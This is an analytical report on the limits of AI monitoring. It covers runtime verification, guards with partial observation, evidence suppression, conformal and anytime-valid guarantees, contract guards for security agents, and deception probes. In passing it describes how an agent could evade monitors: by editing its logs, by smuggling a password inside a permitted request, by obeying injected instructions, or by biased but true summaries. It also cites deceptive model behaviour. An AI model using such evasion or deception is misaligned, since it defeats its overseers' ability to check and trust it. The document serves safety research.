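Earlier we met monitors that check a growing record of a system's actions against a formal rule and answer "yes", "no" or, so far, neither. Computer scientists call this *runtime verification*. A "no" means that the system has broken the rule, so we can treat it as a flag. Such a monitor is sound if no continuation of the record could overturn its verdicts.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* defines completeness separately for the two verdicts. Since the system might run forever, the definitions concern infinite records, although the monitor has only ever read a finite part:

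- A monitor is *violation complete* if, for every infinite record that breaks the rule, it is certain to reach "no" after some finite part of the record.
- A monitor is *satisfaction complete* if, for every infinite record that satisfies the rule, it is certain to reach "yes" after some finite part of the record.

A rule is *monitorable* if some monitor is sound and also complete in at least one of these ways.

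For the rule "never delete a backup", a monitor that sees every deletion can flag each breach as it happens and nothing else, so its flags can be both sound and complete. It can never reach the verdict "yes", however, because a later deletion could still break the rule. A year without flags shows only that the system has kept its backups so far.

The rule "every request is eventually answered" is much harder to monitor, because every finite record has some continuations that satisfy it and others that break it. A request that has waited for a week could still be answered, and a system that has answered every request so far might ignore the next one. So no sound monitor can ever return "yes" or "no" for this rule.

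Adding a time limit to a rule lets the monitor detect breaches. Under the rule "every request is answered within five minutes", the monitor can flag a breach as soon as five minutes have passed without an answer, but it still can't reach "yes" while new requests may arrive. If the rule covers only requests made in the first hour, the monitor can always reach a verdict within an hour and five minutes. The proof assumes that time keeps advancing, because otherwise infinitely many actions could occur before the deadline. Many agent sessions have a natural time limit because they end, and a monitor can then check whether the agent answered every request.

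### Situations that look the same

So far we have assumed that the monitor sees every action that matters. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) works out what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's main example, an AI agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record of the successful check remains and is still true of the old draft, but it is no longer a good reason to mark the application as ready.

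A guard has to accept or reject the agent's request to mark the draft as ready. Suppose that nothing has recorded the edit. There are two possible situations:

| Situation | What the readiness service reports | What an edit-tracking service would report | Is the request acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oma has not edited the draft | Nothing new | Nothing new | Yes |
| Oma has edited the draft | Nothing new | An edit | No |

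If the guard has only the readiness service, it can't tell the two situations apart, so it must accept the request in both or reject it in both. More computation can't reveal the edit, but a connection to the edit-tracking service would.

Alglave and Cousot prove a general version of this result. Their guard is sound if it accepts only acceptable requests. To build the best sound guard:

1. List the situations that might be the actual one, and group together those that produce the same observations.
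2. Accept a request only if it is acceptable in every situation in the group.
3. No sound guard can accept more than this, because accepting any other group would mean accepting an unacceptable request in at least one situation.

This guard accepts exactly the acceptable requests if no group is mixed, that is, if any two situations that look the same require the same decision. No guard can achieve this if some group is mixed. Adding situations to the list can only make the guard accept fewer requests, so it is safe to include situations that could never happen.

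In a monitor, acceptance corresponds to silence and rejection to a flag, and the event is that the request is unacceptable. A guard that accepts only acceptable requests is then a monitor that stays silent only when there is no event, which this report calls complete. The best such guard is the complete monitor that raises the fewest flags. Its flags need not be sound. As Alglave and Cousot point out, a rejection only withholds permission. The guard can correctly give a reason for a rejection only if that reason holds in every situation in the group. Without the edit-tracking service, it could report that it cannot confirm the check is current, but not that Oma has edited the draft.

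We can also build a sound monitor, by flagging a group only if the event occurred in every situation in it. The two designs differ only in what they do with mixed groups, and mixed groups can include nearly everything. Recall the version of the running example in which the event is a data leak and the monitor sees only whether the agent sent a file:

| What the monitor sees | Sessions with a leak | Sessions without a leak |
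|---|---|---|
| File sent | 90 | 9,999 |
| No file sent | 10 | 989,901 |

Both groups contain harmful and harmless sessions, so a complete monitor has to flag all 1,000,000 sessions and a sound one can't flag any. Information that is very useful on average may barely help with a guarantee. When the monitor could also see the recipient, the share of uncertainty that its features could remove rose from 37% to 75%, but it could identify only 9,899 harmless transfers for certain. A complete monitor would still have to flag the other 990,101 sessions, and a sound monitor still couldn't flag any.

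Developers who want an exact guard therefore need enough sources of information to distinguish every acceptable situation from every unacceptable one. A given set of sources is easy to check if the list of situations is short. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast for long lists.

### When evidence can go missing

An attacker can make two situations look alike by destroying the evidence that would distinguish them. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that collect reports from several machines. The attacker can cut a machine off, or delay or block its reports, but can't forge or alter them.

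They want a monitor to be *sound*, which for them means that it gives neither false alarms nor false all-clears; *decisive*, so that it never answers "unknown"; and *available*, so that it always answers by a deadline. They prove that no monitor can have all three properties if the evidence for a breach has to come from at least two machines and there is no limit on how long a report may take.

Suppose that the breach is an agent reading customer records on one machine and uploading them from another. Consider two possible runs:

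- In the first run, the agent reads the records and uploads them, and the attacker blocks the report of the upload.
- In the second run, the agent reads the records and uploads nothing, so there is no second report.

By the deadline, the monitor has received the same report in both runs, so it has to give the same answer. A flag would be a false alarm in the second run and an all-clear would be wrong in the first, so the only sound answer is "unknown".

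Many monitors in use have only two outputs, a flag or no flag, so they must report "unknown" as one or the other. If the software records a missing report as "no flag", people will read it as an all-clear. Kekatos and colleagues consider this worse than an ordinary miss, because the attack itself produces the all-clear.

A monitor can raise a flag without complete evidence. If both reports arrive, the breach happened, whatever other reports are missing. An all-clear, however, requires the monitor to verify that it has every report. Machines can make this possible by numbering their reports, so that a monitor with reports 1, 2 and 4 can detect that report 3 is missing. Losing the latest report leaves no gap in the numbers, so each machine also regularly sends the number of its most recent report. If that message doesn't arrive, the monitor returns "unknown". A machine must send this message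 even when it has nothing new to report, because the monitor couldn't otherwise distinguish having nothing to report from a blocked report. The overhead is one message per machine per period, however busy the machine is.

The researchers tested this system on a robot surveillance swarm whose plans came from a language model. When they deliberately caused faults, the system gave no false all-clears, while a simpler system that used whatever evidence arrived gave three.

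There are other ways around the result. If all the evidence comes from one machine, no reports have to travel. If reports have a maximum delay, a report still missing after that limit shows that something is wrong. A monitor with no deadline can wait for late reports. However, the proof that this system is sound assumes that machines report their own activity accurately. An AI agent that can edit its machine's log before it is sent breaks this assumption, and the monitor then needs an independent source of evidence.

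### What Rice's theorem rules out

The monitors above check a system only when it acts. It would be better to know in advance that a program will never misbehave, but people often cite Rice's theorem (1953) as proof that this is impossible. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide in finite time, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

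We can prove this for the property "never deletes a backup":

1. Suppose that a checker could decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a backup.
2. Take any program M, and write a new program that first runs M in a simulation, where it can't affect any real files, and then deletes a backup.
3. The new program deletes a backup if M eventually finishes, and never does if M runs forever.
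4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

For example, M could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Certifying that the new program is safe would then require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists. This example comes from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), which separates two questions that Rice's theorem combines. The first is whether a procedure can eventually confirm every breach without ever reporting a false one. The second is whether a procedure can do the same for compliance.

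| Rule for the program | Can we confirm every breach? | Can we confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

For the first rule, we can run the program and wait for a breach. For the second, we can run the program once with each secret, and if the published values differ, we have found a leak. But if one run publishes a value and the other publishes nothing, the second run may just be slow, so we can't yet call it a leak. In the last row, a time limit of T steps makes everything decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program for all T steps.

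Several papers apply Rice's theorem to AI, and they are useful mainly for stating when it applies. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) requires that the programs can express any computation and that the property is a non-trivial one about behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a finished record of what a program did, since that record is finite.

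*The Two Boundaries* also concludes that no runtime monitor can determine, for every program, whether the program's next action will violate a policy. This is true if the monitor has to predict the action, because the program might compute forever before it does anything. The conclusion doesn't apply to a monitor that waits until the program requests an action, such as deleting a file, and then checks the request.

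The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that has no way to delete files will never delete a backup. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but that developers could build systems with guarantees from the start. The theorem doesn't cover a language model that reads and writes texts of limited length, because such a model has only finitely many possible inputs, although there are too many to check in practice.

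A checker can also avoid mistakes by declining to certify some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that any written rules for recognising safe programs that never admit an unsafe one will omit some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such difficulties were not typical and came mostly from programs designed to cause them. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so if the program's author is an AI that may be trying to get past the check.

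### Learning what counts as an error

Nobody can write down a rule that separates true statements from false ones, so a monitor for *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a language model produces as if they were true, has to learn from examples. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when this can work in principle.

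The setup has a list of possible worlds, and each world determines which statements are true. The detector is given the list but not which world is the actual one. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each example, it outputs a guess about whether the language model ever hallucinates. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point onwards, however long that takes.

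They prove that a detector can succeed only if it would also be possible to work out which world is the actual one from the same examples. For many lists of worlds, it isn't. Suppose that we number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The language model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. We can defeat any detector as follows:

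1. Show it statement 1 repeatedly. These examples fit world 1, so the detector must eventually guess "hallucinates".
2. Show it statement 2 repeatedly until it guesses "hallucinates" again, as it must in case this is world 2.
3. Continue in the same way with statements 3, 4 and so on.

The detector eventually receives every statement as an example, so its examples are the same ones it would receive if every statement were true. In that case the language model never hallucinates, but the detector has output "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

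Not every infinite list causes this problem. If the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number, a detector can succeed, because the smallest number shown so far will eventually be the unknown number itself. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly use this as an example where no detector can succeed, but the error doesn't affect the theorem.

Detection becomes possible for every list of worlds if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, and every statement eventually appears with a correct label. The detector checks whether the language model would produce each false statement it receives. It flags the model as hallucinating once it finds one that the model would produce, and until then it reports that the model doesn't hallucinate. Its flags are therefore sound from the first example. It is complete only in the long run, and we don't know how long we have to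 wait before the absence of a flag is informative.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The result does show why examples of errors are valuable, but it assumes much more than any developer has, since people can't label every possible statement and sometimes get labels wrong. We don't yet know how many labelled errors a detector needs or whether it can tolerate wrong labels. The detector also determines only whether a language model ever hallucinates, which we can already assume for current models. Most users need to know whether a particular answer is false.

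### Limiting false alarms over an unlimited run

When a monitor can't be sound, it may still be possible to guarantee that false alarms are rare. This is difficult when an agent takes many actions in a session, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm.

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) limit the probability that a monitor will ever raise a false alarm, even if it runs forever. Their monitors test whether a system's surroundings behave as a model predicts. The model gives a range of probabilities for what will happen next, and an alarm is false if the true probabilities are always within that range.

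The monitor works like a gambler who bets against the model. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes all of it at every step. The bets must be fair, which means that the gambler can't expect to gain if the model is correct. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α. The probability of a false alarm is then at most α, for the following reason:

1. If the model is correct, the gambler's expected money never exceeds 1, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop.
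2. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. The expected money is then at least 1/α multiplied by the probability of ever reaching it.
3. So 1/α multiplied by that probability is at most 1, which means that the probability is at most α.

In one of their examples, an agent moves left or right along a line and sometimes slips the wrong way. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. One fair bet on a move to the right multiplies the money by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it doesn't. Even at 85%, the expected multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the gambler loses on average. But suppose a wind that the model omits makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time. The money then typically grows by about 4.6% per move. With α at 5%, the alarm threshold is 20 units, which the gambler would typically reach after about 67 moves to the right.

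The guarantee doesn't limit misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it for any α, and a badly designed monitor may miss an obvious problem. For example, the same wind reduces the success rate of leftward moves to 55%. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed, which is within the model's range. A monitor that counts successes without recording their direction would raise no alarm.

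The limit also applies to each run separately. With α at 1%, a million harmless runs could produce about 10,000 false alarms, as many as in the running example, so most alarms could still be false. The monitor detects a mismatch between the model and the world, which may be harmless, and an agent can do harm in a world that behaves exactly as predicted. Using this method on an AI agent would first require a range of probabilities for what should happen next, which is much harder to provide for an agent that browses the web than for one that moves along a line.

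### Limiting misses with labelled examples

*Conformal* methods use a set of labelled cases to choose a threshold, without needing a model of the world. They can limit misses as well as false alarms. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) uses one to build a warning system that misses less than a chosen share of dangerous situations.

Suppose that we have n sessions known to contain the event, and a monitor that gives each session a score:

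1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Flag any new session whose score is at least as high as the kth lowest.
3. If a new session with the event is like the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the k lowest places, so the probability of a miss is at most k / (n + 1).

With 99 known events and k = 10, the monitor misses at most 10% of new events on average. To limit misses to 5%, we need only 19 known events if we set the threshold at the lowest score among them.

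"On average" here includes averaging over the sets of events we might have collected, so an unlucky set could give a threshold that misses far more than 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this guarantee from a stronger one that holds for all but a small share of possible sets. Being 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5% takes 59 known events instead of 19, by the calculation used earlier for false alarms. Either number may be hard to reach when events are rare, because people have to find them without relying on the monitor.

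A limit on one kind of error doesn't make a monitor useful, because the rate of the other kind depends on how well the monitor's scores separate good outputs from bad ones. Schirmer and colleagues, who mostly study limits on false alarms, show this with monitors that look for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With the false alarm rate limited to about 30%, monitors that used scores from a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. Monitors that used the solving model's confidence in its own words caught only about half. If we limited misses instead, the weaker scores would lead to more false alarms.

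All of these guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of what we see. Conditions that change after deployment can break this assumption, and so can an attacker who looks for events that receive low scores. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which developers calibrate a language model while it answers questions alone, then use it in a system where it reads other models' answers first. The questions are the same, but the other models' answers influence its scores, and the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker who controls some of the other models can cause this deliberately.

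Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the miss rate across all events. If 4% of events are of one unusual kind, a monitor could miss all of them and still miss less than 5% of events overall.

### Guards that enforce a written contract

Developers can get much stronger guarantees for an AI agent if they define the event in terms of actions that a guard can intercept. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) does this for agents that look for security weaknesses by attacking a client's systems. Such an agent must be allowed to attack some targets but not others. In the paper's example, the agent may test any subdomain of example.com, but only with GET and HEAD web requests, which fetch information. It may make at most 10,000 requests, can't use local files or start programs, and must send its findings only to the operator's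 dashboard.

A *contract* expresses these instructions formally. Each time the agent attempts an action, the guard checks that:

- the target is within the agreed scope;
- the contract allows this type of action;
- the contract doesn't explicitly forbid it;
- the action would not exceed the budget;
- any information that the action discloses is going to an authorised recipient.

If all five conditions hold, the guard allows the action and adds it to the record. Otherwise it blocks the action. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions telling the agent to send its findings to evil.com, and the agent tries to obey. The guard blocks the request because evil.com is outside the scope.

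The paper proves that the record of allowed actions always satisfies the contract. An empty record satisfies it, and the guard adds an action only if the record would still satisfy it afterwards, so no sequence of attempts can lead to a breach. The proof, which was checked by computer in Lean, assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds even if the agent is trying to break the contract or is obeying an attacker. If the event is "the agent attempts an action that the contract doesn't permit", and a blocked action counts as a flag, the guard is both sound and complete.

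This depends on what David and colleagues call the *Effect Observability Assumption*, which requires the guard to intercept every relevant action. Applying the proof to a real system involves three conditions:

- The software that describes actions to the guard has to describe each one correctly.
- Every action has to reach the guard before it takes effect, and must not take effect if the guard blocks it.
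- The description has to include every disclosure that the contract is meant to control.

The Lean proof doesn't establish any of these, so engineers have to establish them for each system. The guard has to intercept requests before they are encrypted. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a guard in the core of the operating system can read a request's destination but not whether it is a GET request. If the agent can install a tool that communicates through some other route, the guard misses those actions and the proof no longer applies.

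The descriptions also leave out some information, such as the content of a web request. They include its destination, type and size. Suppose an agent hides a stolen password in a permitted request to a permitted server. The guard cannot distinguish this from a harmless request with the same description, so the two requests form the kind of mixed group that Alglave and Cousot describe. The contract does not define the hidden password as a breach, because the software never declared a disclosure. The agent's intentions are outside the contract for the same reason.

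The operator can also write the wrong contract. For instance, "subdomains of example.com" is ambiguous because some of those addresses may lead to another company's servers. If the contract includes such a server by mistake, the guard will let the agent attack it without raising a flag.

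## What is a detector of hidden states such as deception detecting?

A guard that checks an agent's actions can have exact guarantees because each action either happened or didn't. For example, an investigator can check the disk to see whether an agent deleted a file. But no log records whether a model deceived someone, because deception depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

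Suppose an agent tells its user that a backup has finished when it hasn't. A "deception monitor" might be meant to detect any of three events:

- The agent said something false.
- The agent lied, meaning that it said something it believed to be false.
- The agent engaged in *strategic deception*, meaning that it tried to give the user a false belief in order to achieve something, such as avoiding an inspection.

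The first event certainly occurred, but the other two did not if the agent had misread an error message. Soundness (F ⇒ E) and completeness (E ⇒ F) are undefined here until we choose which event E stands for.

The choice also changes the measured error rates. Suppose that the 100 events in the running example are strategic deceptions, all of which involve lies. Agents also lie in 1,900 other sessions, perhaps because a user told them to, and the monitor flags 900 of these. The monitor raises the same 10,089 flags whichever event we choose:

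| Event | Sessions with the event | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 100 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Any lie | 2,000 | 49.5% | 0.9% | 9.8% |

### Why does a "cat" signal mean cat?

Choosing the event a monitor should detect doesn't tell us what the trained monitor responds to. Philosophers face a similar question about what thoughts are about. According to causal theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys, a thought is about cats because cats cause it.

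Suppose a signal in someone's brain occurs when they see a cat, and sometimes when they see a small dog in poor light. We want to say that they mistook the dog for a cat. But if the signal means whatever causes it, it means "cat or small dog", and they made no mistake. The *disjunction problem* is that we could explain away any error like this, by adding its cause to the signal's meaning.

Dretske answered that a signal gets its meaning while a teacher is training the learner to respond only to the right things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a small dog would also have triggered the signal during training if the learner had seen one. So unless we appeal to what the teacher intended, the learner may have learned "cat or small dog" all along.

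Fodor's own answer is *asymmetric dependence*. On this account, a signal means "cat" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cats cause the signal.
2. Anything else that causes the signal does so only because cats do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and isn't just a fact about how the signal developed.

Small dogs trigger the signal only by being mistaken for cats, so they would stop triggering it if cats did. Cats would still trigger it if small dogs stopped, perhaps because the person bought glasses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Fodor stated the conditions in terms of laws so that they would also work for the word "bunyip", which names a mythical creature that has never caused anything.

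Critics ask why the dependence should hold. A small dog triggers the signal through its size, shape and fur, and it isn't clear why these would stop working if cats no longer triggered it. The natural explanation is that the person mistakes the dog for a cat, but this assumes that the signal already means "cat", which the theory was supposed to explain. The theory also has difficulty with things that nobody can tell apart. People once couldn't distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, and called both jade. Anything that stopped one from triggering the thought "jade" would have stopped the other too, so the dependence runs both ways and, under the theory, the thought can't mean either mineral.

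A deception probe might also flag fiction, role-play and conversations about lying. We could say that its flag means "deception" and is often wrong, or that it means "deception or fiction" and is often right. Developers have an easier task than Fodor, because they can state which event they want to detect. If they choose deception, a flag on a harmless short story is a false alarm, but their choice doesn't show what the probe learned.

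Fodor's test is still useful for finding that out. A probe might flag fiction because it resembles deception, or it might flag deception only when it resembles fiction. The second is a real possibility if developers trained the probe on a model playing the part of a liar, and such a probe could miss deception that doesn't resemble fiction. The example of jade also applies. If the model in the training examples lies exactly when someone instructs it to, researchers can't tell from those examples whether the probe learned to detect lying or obedience to an instruction to lie. They need new examples in which the model lies without being told to, or is told to lie and doesn't.

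### A probe trained on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained several probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. One of them learned from pairs of instructions, by a method that von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026):

1. Take a true statement about science and put it after an instruction to be honest. Put the same statement after an instruction to be dishonest.
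2. Record the model's activations as it processes each token of the statement, except the last five.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction came first.

The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can't rely on its wording. But the label records only which instruction was given. Nobody is deceived in the "dishonest" examples. Each contains most of a true statement, which the researchers supplied, not the model.

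The probe's score for a response is the average of its scores over all the response's tokens. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They reported a hit rate of at least 96% at this false alarm rate.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold at the score that 1% of *tokens* exceeded, pooled across responses. It should have averaged the scores within each response and used the value that 1% of *responses* exceeded. With this correction, the hit rate fell to 73.2%. On the same data, a probe's hit rate can fall only if its threshold rises, so the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of the everyday responses.

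If a detector caught 73% of deceptive sessions and falsely flagged 1% of honest ones, a flag would multiply the odds of deception by 73. This figure applies only to ordinary requests like those in the Alpaca dataset, not to honest sessions that resemble deception.

### What else triggers the probe?

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on cases of this kind. The model was sarcastic about the Mona Lisa, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", spoke as a medieval peasant, recited a deceptive line as an actor would, or translated one. The researchers labelled all these responses honest because the model was openly doing what the user had asked, but the probes often flagged them. According to Gupta and colleagues, the probes' developers had acknowledged that the probes may detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

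Von Klinski and colleagues label similar cases the opposite way. They asked three models factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then while playing someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. A probe that flags a medieval character's false statement therefore scores a hit under their labels but a false alarm under those of Gupta and colleagues. A probe can't do well on both tests, so we have to decide which event we want to detect before a poor result on either one can show that the probe is bad.

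The experiments by von Klinski and colleagues also help to explain what the probes learned. They report an AUROC for how well each probe ranks true answers as more honest than false ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At first, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could do well merely by recognising the instructions to play a character. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after those instructions. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". These were the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

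| Probe | Each answer after its own instructions | Both answers after the character's instructions | Correct answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructed dishonesty | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-played dishonesty | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the two older probes usually ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more honest than the correct one. We would expect this if they had partly learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in models trained to be honest.

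The new probe's training examples include questions with instructions to give a wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. The researchers point out that its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. But other confounders probably remain. Cooney and colleagues designed a probe that reads a model's activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?" With Gemma 4, this probe was almost perfect on all three tests for known confounders, but it scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

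Probes also miss many lies. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench*, a benchmark that includes models instructed to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a *balanced accuracy* near 50% in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest cases left unflagged, so a monitor that never flags anything also gets 50%.

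Cooney and colleagues worried that some models in such tests might not be lying, because training can change what a model believes or give it a habit of saying certain words. They trained 13 models whose chains of thought showed that they knew the truth. One type acts on the belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill method was 52%, compared with 85% when ordinary models were instructed to lie. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still contained some information about lying that was lost when the threshold was applied.

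Much of the earlier success may be due to the models having been instructed to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) examines a different detector, whose overall AUROC was 0.94 on one model and 0.98 on another. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for deception that nobody had asked for.

A probe can also do well without access to the deceiver's internal state. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Google's Gemini carried out tasks under pressure, and a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then processed the transcripts. A probe on GLM's activations detected Gemini's falsifications with an AUROC of 0.979, although it had no information about Gemini's intentions beyond what the transcripts revealed. The result supports using probes to classify text with little compute, but not the idea that they detect what a model is hiding.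 At a threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%.

Deception may not correspond to a single internal state. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones, with over 90% accuracy in the best cases. They then repeatedly removed the direction in the activations that a probe was using and looked for another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes building probes for particular kinds of deception rather than one probe for all of them.

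### Can anyone label strategic deception?

To measure how well a detector finds strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that no collection of such examples exists, and they describe three problems with building one.

Suppose developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model might be trying to mislead Alice, or it might be responding by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. To find out which, we could change what the model believes about Alice. If it still gives a wrong answer after learning that she already knows the right one, a reflex is more likely.

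**Role-play.** In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is told it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, and added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, but Gemini may have been playing a part, like an actor who speaks false lines without trying to fool the audience. When told it could stop role-playing, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini.

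The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept insisting that it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie, so a lie detector should not flag it.

All three problems depend on what it means for a model to believe something. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, a single transcript is rarely enough to label an example, because we also need to know what the model would have done in other situations. Beliefs are harder to attribute to models than to animals, whose motives we can usually guess. A model's beliefs also change easily with its prompt, and a model that only produces text takes no other actions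 that could contradict it.

They consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but insufficient:

1. **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** Known falsehoods are much easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and how to treat fiction.
2. **Take labels from the chain of thought.** This works for current models when they write that they intend to deceive. But it labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch deception that the model doesn't write down.
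3. **Train a known belief into a model.** Researchers then have to check that the model really holds the belief, which requires the same methods as for any other model.
4. **Study deception that arises naturally.** Agents' actions provide better evidence than their words, and the authors are optimistic about this approach. However, natural cases have many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
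5. **Hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on strategic ones.** They might, but nobody can check without examples of strategic deception.

By this argument, deception probes may work, but nobody yet knows their hit rate for the event that worries safety researchers most. Cooney and colleagues add that proving a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

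### Settling for a simpler event

Developers may not need to know whether a model meant to deceive anyone. Cooney and colleagues distinguish the *strong hope* that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes from the *weak hope* that they will help find bad behaviour. A detector can fulfil the weak hope even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, because investigators can combine it with other evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly defend their broad definition of lying by arguing that a false claim can harm a user whatever the model's reason for making it.

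This reply also makes testing easier. If a detector is meant to flag an agent pursuing a forbidden task, researchers can label cases from the agent's actions without settling what the agent believed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage, and its tests include agents that pursue a hidden side task while working for a bank. The probe reads activations, but a judge labels each step by whether it pursues the side task. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors of well-specified behaviour in current models would be valuable, but they regard this as a different problem from detecting strategic deception.

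The reply is convincing when the detector raises a flag, because an investigator can then look for the harm directly, and a flag for a known falsehood is worth checking even if it turns out to come from a role-play. The reply is weaker when the detector raises no flag, because a model can deceive without saying anything false. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and every sentence in such a summary could be true, so a falsehood detector would have nothing to detect. *AgentDecept* also suggests that other forms of deception are harder to catch. When the target included concealment and equivocation as well as falsification, the hit rate at the 2% setting fell from 56.8% to 35.9%.

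A developer with a good falsehood detector could reasonably use its flags to choose which sessions to investigate, but could not cite a lack of flags as evidence that a model has no hidden goals. That would require knowing how often the detector catches strategic deception.

### How the labels change the reported accuracy

Research on human lies shows how much the choice of labels can matter. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to use computers to detect lies from people's words. It combines the results of 3,653 classifiers and estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half the statements were lies.

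With people, researchers can sometimes establish the truth independently, for example by staging a mock crime or showing someone a video and then asking about it. Only 12.46% of the reports in the review used such data. More often, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply, although people told to lie may borrow from real memories. Other researchers inferred the truth from court decisions or people's impressions.

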